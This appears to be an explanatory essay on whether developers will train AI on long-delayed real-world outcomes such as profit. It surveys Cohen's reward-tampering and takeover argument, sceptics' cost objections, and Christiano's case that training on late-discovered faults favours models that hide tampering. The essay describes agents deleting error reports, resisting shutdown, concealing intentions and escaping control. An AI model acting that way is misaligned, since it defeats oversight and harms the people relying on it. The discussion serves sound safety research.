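# Outcome-based reinforcement learning over real-world horizons: whether it is feasible and whether it will be used

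## What it means to train on long-run results in the real world

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers used it to build programs that beat people at chess and Go, and AI companies now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In most of that work the score arrives quickly, when a game ends or a program is tested. A more ambitious approach could train on results that take weeks, months or years to appear in the real world, such as a company's profit.

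Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume this ambitious kind of training. Sceptics reply that it would be dangerous and too expensive, and that it is unnecessary because present systems get most of their ability from imitating people. The two sides often mean different things by "outcomes" and "long horizons", so it matters how these terms are defined.

### How the training works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, mostly written by people, and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word or fragment of a word more accurately. Pretraining does not reward the model for accomplishing tasks. A pretrained model asked for a business plan writes the kind of plan that is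 likely given its training data, whether or not the plan would make money.

Reinforcement learning then treats the same network as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what the system has seen so far. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the start until a score arrives. It can be a single written solution to a maths problem or a coding agent's whole session of reading files, editing them and running commands. The score is called the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as a search through possible policies for one that maximises expected future rewards.

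A simple version of one kind of update that developers use for language models starts with a maths problem whose answer is known. The model attempts the problem eight times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training procedure then shifts the weights to make every word choice in the two successes a little more likely and every word choice in the six failures a little less likely, with those differences setting the size of the push. The change in the weights $\theta$ is proportional to $\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$, where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $\tau_i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average score, and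 $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the policy produces that attempt. The developer repeats this over many problems.

The procedure doesn't take into account why an attempt succeeded. It reinforces a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning, and it makes a brilliant step less likely if the attempt later goes wrong. Working out which actions caused the result, which researchers call credit assignment, happens only statistically, across many attempts. If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The update also has to wait for the scores, which takes seconds for a maths problem. Training on a company's five-year profit in the same way would require several attempts at running a company and a five-year wait for the scores.

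### Judging the work or judging the result

The update above is outcome-based because it depends only on the final answer. A developer could instead have a person or another model read the solution line by line and reward steps that look right. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, described these options in 2022 as two ends of a spectrum. At the process-based end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly. At the outcome-based end, the developer optimises the whole system against its final results without supervising how it reaches them.

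Software is a good example because people already judge it in both ways. A programmer can read new code, reason about what each function and line does, and conclude that the program will work before anyone has run it. That is process-based judgement, and a model trained on it would earn reward for code that a competent reviewer approves. People can also release the program and see over the next six months whether it crashes and whether customers renew. A model trained on those results would earn reward for code that turned out well, even if no reviewer could say why it did.

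Ought makes the same comparison for a system that advises a business. In the outcome-based version, the developer trains a neural network to make decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, and scores it on business returns or some other long-term measure. This version is modeled on MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi to expert level without human examples. In the process-based version, the system imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, and AI tools help the supervisor evaluate them. In a mixed version, the system imitates human decisions but uses a prediction of the long-term measure to choose among options that look about equally good.

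Ought preferred process because it works on tasks where nobody can collect the outcomes and because it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. But the spectrum alone doesn't pick out the training under debate, since a test suite that runs in ten seconds on a developer's server is also outcome-based. Test results differ from results gathered over the six months after release in where they come from and how long they take to arrive.

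### Three meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" causes a good deal of confusion here, because researchers use it for at least three different quantities.

In the older technical sense, a horizon is counted in steps. The textbook chapter *1.5 Agent Design Space* defines a finite-horizon planner as an agent that looks ahead a fixed number of stages, and gives the two-stage example of a doctor who first orders a test and then chooses a treatment. Many reinforcement learning methods also multiply each reward by a discount factor, slightly below one, for every step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its original value; with 0.999, it counts for about 37%. A designer can therefore change how many steps ahead a system looks by changing one number. But a step has no fixed length in time, so the doctor's two stages might take an afternoon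 or half a year.

A newer sense of "horizon", from the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person would need for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. In a correction published by METR (2026), a co-author explains that the figure stands for the amount of human labour a model can replace, and that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says "several times faster". Many readers mistake the figure for the length of time a model can work alone. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

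The calendar delay matters most for the dispute. It is the time between an action and the moment when anyone can score its result, and it can differ greatly from the human time. Suppose a model takes an hour to move a large program from one programming language to another, a task that would take an engineer a full week, and an automatic test suite then needs ten minutes to check the work. The human time is 40 hours, the model may have taken several hundred steps, and the calendar delay is at most 70 minutes. (The model here is forty times faster than the engineer, well above METR's typical ratio, but the delay would still be much shorter than the human time if it were only five times faster.) A developer could run a thousand copies in parallel and have a thousand scores in the same 70 minutes.

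Suppose a model sets the price of an annual subscription. That is one step, and a manager might spend twenty minutes on it, so it is a short task by METR's measure. But whether the price was right depends on how many customers renew, which nobody will know for a year. Training on that result means waiting the year, however fast the model thinks. A rising time horizon on METR's charts is therefore evidence about the difficulty of the work models can do, but little evidence about whether anyone is training them on slow results.

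### Four conditions

With these distinctions in hand it is possible to say fairly exactly what the disputed training is. Real-world outcome training, as the term will be used from here on, meets four conditions:

- The score comes from the actual world, not from a simulation or an answer key.
- It judges results. A manager's approval of a plan doesn't count.
- It arrives weeks or more after the actions it judges.
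- It changes the weights. A model that reads last month's sales figures and revises its plan has used a real result, but if the weights stay as they were, nobody has trained it on that result.

Four cases show how the conditions divide things up.

| Case | Score from the actual world? | Judges results? | Weeks or more of delay? | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maths answer checked against a key | No | Yes | No, seconds | Yes |
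| A coding task with tests | No, a resettable software setting | Yes | No, minutes or hours | Yes |
| A product tuned on user clicks | Yes | Yes | Usually not, seconds to days | Yes |
| A company run for profit over years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer trains on the profit |

Current training commonly uses tasks like the maths answer and the coding task. Both have what developers call a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute, and METR says that anything a program can grade can become a training environment. A coding task that would take a person a month still belongs in the same row of the table, as long as its tests run quickly.

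Tuning a product on clicks comes closer to training on long-run real-world results than people sometimes notice. Ought describes a search engine whose developer adjusts the network so that users give high ratings to the documents it finds. Users' reactions are real events that the system helped to cause, so only the long delay is missing. A click is a poor measure of what the company wants, which is a customer who is still there next year. This makes the click a proxy outcome, an early measurement used in place of the later result that matters.

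The condition in the last column matters in the company case because a developer could put a model trained only on text and short tasks in charge of a business and never use the profits to update its weights. The business would run on AI without real-world outcome training. The dispute is about training in which the years of profit and loss shape the policy.

### Why long-run reward alarms some researchers

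*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, gives an example close to a company run for profit. As quoted in the blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a developer who designates money as the reward could train an agent to maximise profit on an online retail platform. The article focuses on "long-term planning agents". Jakub Kraus, interviewing lead author Michael Cohen for the Center for AI Policy, gave the definition as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen replied that reinforcement learners with long horizons are the central example in current research.

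The argument goes back to *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). Designers send an agent a large reward to signal that something in the world has gone well. The agent receives only the signal, and nothing it observes can settle whether to pursue the good state of the world or the signal itself. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain this with a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera shows the number to the agent, which acts to maximise it. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. A capable agent has reason to test which one determines the reward, and can do so by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent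 does best by controlling what the camera sees.

In the retail company, the profit figure corresponds to the box. It reaches the training procedure as a value in a computer's memory, so every good quarter fits two explanations of the reward equally well: the business earned money, or the memory held a large number. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent with a good enough understanding of its own training would see that it could write to the memory directly. Doing so would give it the maximum reward at every step, however the business did.

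An agent that faked its own accounts would be useless, and its owners would switch it off. That would end its reward, so a policy that maximises long-run reward must also prevent shutdown. Cohen and Hutter add that the risk of interruption never falls to zero and that more energy and control can always lower it further, which puts the agent in competition with people for resources. Bengio and colleagues note that such an agent would also do best to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. The *Science* paper therefore expresses doubt that testing would expose the danger, and proposes that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type.

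All this depends on the long horizon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that reward tampering may become a more severe problem in agents that act over longer timescales. Cohen's remedy, which he described to the Center for AI Policy, is to shorten the horizon by sealing the agent in a room with one human user and ending the episode before the door opens. Nothing the agent does to the outside world can then affect the reward it is maximising. He concedes that this confinement would be inconvenient for some kinds of business. An agent whose reward is a company's profit over years couldn't work under it at all.

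Cohen lists his assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do, and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering would increase its reward. Experiments with its own inputs must not have extreme downsides, and a takeover must be possible. Some critics reject the premise that the agent would seek reward. *Existential risks from AI?* points out that reinforcement can work by making a response more or less probable, much as in the eight-attempt update above, without the learner placing any value on reward. Cohen answers a related objection in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He argues that an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only by working out what earns reward in each and then pursuing it, and that an agent that has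 learned this strategy would find that it works elsewhere too.

The claim in the same essay covers only systems capable of taking over the world if they tried. Cohen doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose that threat, except by helping people build something stronger. The argument describes what a certain class of agents would probably do, and Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that it doesn't address which agents people are likely to build.

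## The case that such training is impractical

The best-known sceptics of real-world outcome training argue that it is too expensive for what it returns, or that it is unnecessary because cheaper training produces the same abilities. They don't argue that it is impossible, and they contradict one another on whether it is needed.

### The real world has no reset

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman describe the basic technical difficulty in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). Suppose a system gets its only reward after $H$ steps. If every step carries a probability $p$ of hitting a dead end, an attempt succeeds with probability $(1-p)^H$, which shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. With a 2% risk per step, about 36% of 50-step attempts succeed. At 500 steps, only about one attempt in 24,000 does. A developer using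 the eight-attempt update would then nearly always see eight failures, and the model would learn nothing from them.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had two advantages over a system trained on real-world outcomes. The rules of a board game allow few moves at any point, and a program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which is impossible with a real company.

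The exponential formula is close to a worst case because it assumes that every mistake is fatal and that the risk is fixed. Most businesses survive a bad month, and a better model makes fewer fatal mistakes. Barak and Edelman say only that the signal "may" fall exponentially. The lack of a reset is harder to get around because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) centres his argument on this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, says that a field of work has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable before current training can master it. In coding, a developer can copy a software project a thousand times, remove the same feature from each copy, and have a thousand agents put it back. It is just as easy to check whether an agent has used an ordinary website correctly, for example by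 ordering the right item, yet Patel finds that models have improved much more slowly at this. He thinks one reason is that a thousand agents can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of sites like Gmail or Slack instead, but for now that takes a lot of human labour.

Patel expects AI systems to build such imitations themselves before long. He sees no equivalent for starting a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. Each attempt has to happen in the world and may take months or years, and nobody can rerun it thousands of times with small changes to see which action mattered. A developer could run a thousand AI-managed shops at once, but they would have different streets, customers and rivals, so differences in profit would reflect those conditions as well as the AI's decisions. Credit assignment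 would still be possible in principle, but it would require far more attempts than a coding task does.

Patel says models need so much repetition because their sample efficiency is poor. He puts it at about a millionth of a person's during training, a round number that he doesn't derive. The slow progress on websites is some evidence for his explanation, but he also gives other causes for it: models see little good material of this kind in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text.

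Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has a similar worry. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025), he writes that training on very long tasks is coming to resemble complex robotics research, where end-to-end reinforcement learning (training the whole behaviour on the final result) is not the leading method. Reinforcement learning researchers usually rely on simulators that let many copies learn in parallel, but Lambert says that the harder the problem, the less they can count on parallel copies or repeated tries.

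He was describing a move from maths and coding answers, for which models in training then produced 10,000 to 100,000 tokens each, to tasks that would need 1 million to 100 million tokens and many rounds of interaction before a single score. Some of these tasks would take hours or days to give any feedback.

Lambert also describes how such training could succeed. Researchers might find training methods that spread one final score usefully over millions of tokens. These methods would also have to work with attempts that an older version of the model had started, since long attempts finish at different times and waiting for all of them wastes hardware. Simple methods have done better than expected before. For maths and code, scoring only the final answer, at larger scale, worked better than having a second model grade each intermediate step, which had seemed the most promising route.

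Lambert contrasts this with Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, generating millions of tokens per request. OpenAI said it had trained the system on tasks that needed a browser and programming tools, using the same methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. Lambert infers that training made the model more reliable at the separate parts of a long task, and that prompting and extra running time joined the parts together. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on a short passage in a launch announcement. If he is right, a product's ability to do long tasks is not evidence that its developer trained it on the final results of such tasks.

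He adds that giving a single score to a very long attempt leaves more room for reward hacking, in which training raises the score in ways that are hard to detect. Overall he calls himself slightly pessimistic. His doubts are about waits of hours or days, so they should apply more strongly to training on a company's profit over five years. But he was judging methods that were changing quickly, and developers can find out by trying whether simple scoring of final results works at all on such long tasks, which is his central question.

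### The missing record of practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because nobody gets good at most things without practice and AI companies don't have the material for their models to practise with. He is arguing against a popular forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and then quickly become superhuman at everything else, without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

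Coding is the main exception, because the text programmers produce is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary about games, without the games. Nothing like GitHub's public store of code exists for the steps people took to close funding rounds.

Reed argues that even if future models learn more from each example, this won't help when there are no examples. He also has two objections to simulating the missing examples. First, developers can't tell whether a model practising in a simulation is really improving unless someone checks it against the real task. Even in coding, he reports, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to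 argue that customers reveal what they want through what they buy. Some of the information that a business needs therefore doesn't exist until somebody offers the product, so no simulator can include it, however intelligent it is.

Hayek's point is the stronger part of the argument. Reed says his claim about the companies' data is partly a guess, and he supports the claim about practice with examples such as Claude, Anthropic's model, which writes convincingly about the board game Dominion without being very good at it. One commenter on the post suggested that developers might gather data cheaply in industries where deployment is easy, such as online software services, and that the resulting skills would transfer elsewhere. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence of such transfer from reinforcement learning. If the transfer turned out to be strong, the shortage of practice material he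 describes would matter much less.

### How much better strategy could gain

Barak and Edelman also doubt that a long-run strategist would be very useful, even if it could be trained. They compare the problem to weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple rules for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same of economies and large organisations, where many people react to one another, so they think extra intelligence would help very little past a certain horizon.

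Barak and Edelman then imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it will improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that has no such explanation. Its only justification might be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like the reason for a queen sacrifice in chess, and the owners would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to get the benefit. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board would be unlikely to agree to this, given how much people already argue about whether a human chief executive is any good.

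Barak and Edelman cite data on Swedish men who took tests on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if running a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%.

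This is weak evidence about the training in dispute. A policy trained on profit would learn whatever raises profit, including any judgement about people or timing that an army test misses, and the difference in pay suggests that companies value something the test doesn't measure. The limits of forecasting also don't fully determine how well strategy can work, because a firm can do well by reacting to events faster than its rivals, without having predicted them. And as one reader commented on Barak's blog, an AI would need only one field in which deep strategy gives an advantage.

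Unpredictability also hinders training more directly. If luck accounts for most of the variation in five-year profits, each company's profit contains little information about the decisions behind it, so the developer needs many more companies to average out the luck.

### Whether anyone needs it

Barak and Edelman's more important claim is that AI will get most of its power from systems with short-term goals, whether or not anyone builds systems with long-term ones. People can judge software, a scientific paper or a bridge design on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the strength of its design before anyone builds it. A ten-year plan for a company has no such test, so nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Training also needs huge numbers of graded examples, which favors work that people can grade immediately. Barak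 and Edelman therefore predict that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, even when those systems go on to act over long periods.

They don't expect learning on the job to change this. A worker takes in perhaps 10 pages a day, or about 2 million tokens a year, while they expect future systems to train on about a trillion tokens. (They equate this with 5 million years of work. Their own figures give 500,000, which still supports their argument.) But the comparison treats all tokens as equally useful. Patel argues that a model can only learn how a particular organisation works, and what mistakes it tends to make there, by being deployed in it, and a trillion tokens of other text can't supply that.

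Barak and Edelman are mainly concerned with whether AI could take over the world, so they compare an AI that can carry out plans over years with the people it would compete against. Those people would have short-term AI, including AI engineers and advisers. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that somebody might build the long-term AI, and they say they aren't calling it impossible. But they deny that it would have a large advantage over a human chief executive helped by short-term AI.

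The alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged Barak and Edelman on this point in the comments under their essay on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that a business that wants good code can judge it without running it, or can run it and see what users say in the first hour. Barak answered that a company would divide the work among separate AI systems, each with its own short-term measure, such as how fast a web page loads. One system would write code and another would be rewarded for finding bugs in it. He also wasn't sure that a company would want to keep adjusting a system's weights after deploying it. He pictured the system as more like a consultant who arrives with thousands of years of programming experience.

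One premise of the essay is now out of date. It stated in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but by 2025 Lambert was describing it as a routine part of training models for maths and code. But that success came on tasks with quick, checkable answers, which is the kind of work the essay predicted AI would be best at.

Neither author appears to have retracted the essay, and Edelman doesn't seem to have discussed it publicly since. Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team as well as teaching at Harvard. His blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) describes exponential improvement in what models can do and lists reward hacking among the problems that developers haven't fully solved, but reports no very significant scheming. In online comments, Barak says that current models basically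 do the task they are given, which is why one copy can monitor another. He says this could change if models began to show persistent long-term goals of their own that stayed the same whether they were acting or monitoring. He also still advises researchers to look for measurable benefits within a few years, because the future beyond that is extremely uncertain. All of this is consistent with the essay, but it is evidence about models trained as they have been so far, and doesn't show what training on long-run results would do.

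### What a week of training would teach

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, predicts that developers won't do reinforcement learning on attempts that last a year. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he estimated the limit at "a week or a month at most". The interview took place in December 2025 and was published in June 2026. The accompanying summary, under the name of the host, Robert Wiblin, shortens the limit to a week and presents Shah's prediction as current practice.

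The extra three weeks matter because training meets all four conditions for real-world outcome training if a month passes between a model's actions and its score, and the score comes from real sales. Shah's prediction rules out a model trained on a company's annual profit, but not one trained on its monthly sales.

If the scoring is imperfect and a model trained on week-long episodes learns to deceive its supervisors, Shah expects it to learn to cheat in whatever way gives a high score by the end of the week. That is very different from trying to seize power, which worries people like Michael Cohen. Seizing power is a useful step towards goals that take a long time to achieve, and training on week-long tasks doesn't obviously reward such goals.

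Shah grants that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out and considers the danger plausible enough to work on, but he doesn't think people should expect it by default. He also takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that worried him.

Shah's argument overlaps with Cohen's proposed remedy, which was also to shorten the horizon, but Cohen wanted to seal the agent in a room as well. A week-long episode with an internet connection lacks that protection, and an agent that could tamper with its reward within the week would have reason to do it. Shah also states his limit on episode length without arguing for it in that exchange, so any reason for developers to stop at a month has to come from the arguments about cost and resets.

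### The sceptics disagree about need

| Author | Impossible? | Uneconomic? | Unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and Edelman | No | Yes: weak signal, small gains | Yes, short-term systems do most of the useful work |
| Shah | Doesn't claim it | Doesn't claim it; predicts episodes of a month at most | Doesn't claim it |
| Patel | No | With present methods, yes | No, models need to learn from deployment |
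| Lambert | No, but it needs major discoveries | Leans towards yes | Partly, and he considers some of it undesirable |
| Reed | No | Slow and expensive | No, most skills require it |

Lambert's reluctance is about continual learning, in which a developer keeps updating a model's weights based on how people use it. Algorithmic feeds such as TikTok's already learn from people in this way, and he doesn't want a far more capable system to do the same with private conversations. He thinks a model that remembers past chats would provide much of the benefit without changing its weights.

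Reed agrees with Barak and Edelman that learning from the real world is slow, painful and expensive, which is why he doubts that superhuman ability will arrive suddenly. Unlike them, he thinks AI companies will have to train models this way anyway, because most of the skills they want can't be learned otherwise. He suggests that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic might take over whole lines of business, one after another, to get the experience.

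Patel goes further and expects that by the end of 2027 models will improve mainly through what they learn after release. In his scenario a model works alongside someone for up to a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains what the model learned into the weights that all users share. This depends on methods for learning more from each session, and those methods have so far only been proposed.

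The scenario would fit within Shah's limit, since no attempt lasts longer than a week. It would also fall a little short of real-world outcome training as defined here, because the score arrives after days and measures user satisfaction, which is only a proxy for whether the work succeeded. But it conflicts with Barak and Edelman's view that training before release would determine many of a system's fundamental abilities. It would also give a developer the tools to collect real results and train on them. Moving to monthly or yearly results would then be a matter of waiting longer for the score.

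If Barak and Edelman are right, a developer loses very little by never taking that step. But if a model can learn to run a business only by running businesses, as Patel and Reed argue, a developer that wants such a model has to pay for the slow training.

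## The case that developers will be drawn to it

Paul Christiano's reply to Barak and Edelman argues that a company might train on long-term results even if it has no use for a long-term planner. He agrees with much of their essay, expecting AI systems to do best, relative to people, at short decisions with clear limits, and he shares their doubts about an AI that outwits humanity through elaborate strategy. But he thinks they considered only developers who train on long-term results because they want a long-term planner.

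### How the judging period grows

Christiano's example is a business whose AI writes its software. The AI has learned from quick feedback how code, servers and users behave, but it may understand the business as a whole less well than the owner does. Christiano thinks the owner will often prefer scoring how the software performs in its first hour after release to judging the code before it runs. A manager learns things from running an engineer's code that they don't learn from reading it, and this matters more as the engineer gets better and the manager becomes less able to follow the engineer's decisions. As its models improve, a developer therefore loses more by judging their work without seeing the results.

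Scoring by results also rewards interference with the measurements. If one of the eight programs in the eight-attempt update has a serious fault but also deletes the error reports, after an hour it looks as good as a program that works, so the update makes both more likely. Christiano also mentions code that fakes user complaints or manipulates the users themselves. He expects small cases of this and doesn't think they are a big deal.

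He worries more about one way of fixing the problem. Suppose the owner discovers the deleted reports three months later, perhaps by talking to users or noticing that customers aren't coming back. The owner might then label such incidents as bad behaviour and add them to the training data. This quickly removes policies that tamper carelessly, but leaves both those that don't tamper and those that tamper only when nobody will find out within three months. Both kinds get the same score, so training can't select for the honest ones.

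The owner only wanted good code and was content to judge it after an hour, but the training now favours whatever still looks good after three months. If a later audit finds a problem from a year earlier and the owner trains on that too, the training will favour whatever still looks good after a year. Christiano compares this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the pattern its developer cared about. The owner wanted an AI that does nothing bad, but the data only record whether anyone eventually noticed bad behaviour.

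He adds that this could happen even if nobody trains on the incidents. Suppose 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it brings a quick benefit, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now. People who discard the systems that misbehave will end up keeping the 5%.

This process can meet all four conditions for real-world outcome training, and the objections about cost mostly don't apply to it. The developer never has to wait, because training can proceed on first-hour scores, with late discoveries added to the data as they turn up. Credit assignment is also easier, because investigators can trace a forged log to the code that forged it, whereas it is hard to tell from five years of profits which decision mattered. Shah's expected limit of a month doesn't rule the process out, since every attempt can be over in an hour. The process would also undo Cohen's remedy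 of ending the episode before the door opens, because things people discover outside the room would still affect the training.

A model trained on the late data learns what people are likely to detect. This is much narrower than what Patel and Reed have in mind and wouldn't make the model a good chief executive, but Christiano thinks it is enough to be dangerous. A system with only human-level skill at long-term planning could still use its better short-term skills to stop people from finding its mistakes. He says that if developers keep training away every failure they can correct, the failures that remain may eventually be ones they can't correct.

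Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that, if developers keep using roughly the techniques of 2022, tampering becomes a problem bad enough to make AI seriously less useful, and does so soon enough to matter. The 40% is not the chance that developers then choose the bad fix, or that AI takes over the world. He put the chance of a takeover closer to 10–20%, depending on the definition. He also thought the tampering problem would help safety researchers by giving them something concrete to work on.

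Barak answers that a company would divide the work among AI systems that check one another, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Christiano agrees that companies will do this, but he compares the owner to someone with no software experience supervising the senior engineers building Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good today. The engineers would propose tests and dispute each other's, and the owner would have to decide who was right. Christiano thinks laypeople get good work from experts mainly by building trust over long periods. Building that trust requires seeing how earlier advice turned out, and training the AI on those outcomes would mean judging its work over a longer period again.

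### Who pays when the measurements are wrong

Edelman's main objection is that businesses would have to ignore the danger Christiano describes. They might do so because everything seems to be going well and nobody listens to the few researchers who raise the alarm. Or they might accept that the danger is real but keep scoring AI systems by results, because more careful companies lose to less careful ones. Edelman argues that in both cases the AI systems would have to hide their tampering so well that executives saw no threat to profits. He expects at least some of the damage to be visible, and people to be very alarmed by it.

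Edelman compares a tampering AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting. These are serious risks for the company itself, and companies spend money to avoid them. Carbon emissions are different because almost all the harm falls on people other than the emitter. He says he would find the argument convincing if almost all the harm from tampering also fell on others, but he is very uncertain whether it does.

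Another commenter answered that most of the harm will indeed fall on society. In their scenario, AI systems start committing something like accounting fraud. Companies discover that punishing the behaviour in training makes it disappear, and regulators then require everyone to train this way. Visible failures decline everywhere, but the systems have only learned to look safe, and catastrophe follows much later, when AI runs enough of the economy to cause one. Each company has acted sensibly from its own point of view, as patients and doctors do when they overuse antibiotics. The commenter admits that the scenario assumes the problem is easier to hide than to solve.

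Christiano grants Edelman more, agreeing that risky tampering would almost certainly cost a business something. But when a problem is common enough to hurt profits, a company can often get rid of it quickly by training a competent model a little more, without dealing with the cause. Edelman may therefore be right that companies would act, but they could do so by lengthening the judging period.

This is a better reply than the one about society bearing the cost, because it works even if companies pay for every incident. But it holds only if the extra training teaches models to avoid detection more readily than to be honest, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that it does. Christiano thought researchers could probably find out by experiment, though he could easily imagine them failing to reach a clear answer. He said if a fairly easy technical solution existed, companies would have a good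 chance of adopting it. Without one, he expected competition to favour companies that were comfortable relying on the extra training.

### Learning from consequences on purpose

In Christiano's account, developers drift into judging long-run results, but some leading researchers think they should do so deliberately. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that AI systems learn mainly from their own experience, in streams that last for months or years. David Silver formerly led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the field's founders.

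They first argue that human data is running out as a source of progress. Most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system, they say, has already been used in training or soon will be. New theorems and technologies aren't in the data, because nobody has discovered them yet. Their example of an alternative to relying on human data is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

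AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can get far beyond its human examples by learning from results. But a computer checks its proofs, as with the maths answers and coding tasks that developers already use, so it provides little evidence about learning from results that take a year. The paper also gives no figures for its claim that progress from human data is slowing. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can go a long way.

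Silver and Sutton argue more generally that when an expert scores an assistant's advice before anyone has acted on it, the assistant can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. They want to replace such judgements with "grounded" rewards, which measure what the action led to. For example, they expect reports from people who have eaten a cake to produce better recipes than an expert's opinion of the recipe would. Ought drew much the same distinction between process and outcomes but preferred process. Silver and Sutton prefer outcomes because they want systems to find things that people wouldn't have approved in advance.

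The paper's examples include a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity for many months, and a language tutor that adapts over months or years and gets its reward from exam results. These agents might take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even do some harm at first, if they help in the long run. The paper also lists profit and sales among the signals that could serve as rewards.

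This is close to real-world outcome training, but not identical to it. A footnote defines reinforcement learning as any adaptation from experience, even if the weights don't change, so a tutor that only remembered a student's earlier lessons would qualify. The delays also vary greatly. A health assistant can learn from last night's sleep, while an exam might be six months away. Another example, an agent rewarded for lower carbon dioxide levels, would have a much bigger problem than delay. One agent's work would hardly change the measurement, so it would learn almost nothing from the reward.

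Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network produce the reward from both what the user says and what happens in the world, so that the agent doesn't blindly pursue one such number. If a user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score for the agent to pursue from day to day. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and the developer would use the answer to adjust the network, gradually changing which measurements count.

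They concede that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. People will have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour was causing concern and change it, and people could correct a bad reward by trial and error before it did too much damage, though they don't claim this would guarantee perfect alignment.

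Christiano's argument applies to the first of these benefits. An agent that adapts whenever people show concern might stop doing harm, or might only hide it from them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies reinforcement learners modelled on the brain, makes a related criticism of correction by trial and error. This method works well today. For example, when a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points by going in circles while on fire, its programmers could change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent tries something like copying itself out of its developer's control or rewriting its own reward, by which time it would be too late to correct the agent.

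The last safety benefit the paper lists is the delay that sceptics see as a drawback. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that take time, and Silver and Sutton think such waits may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

### What investors have paid for

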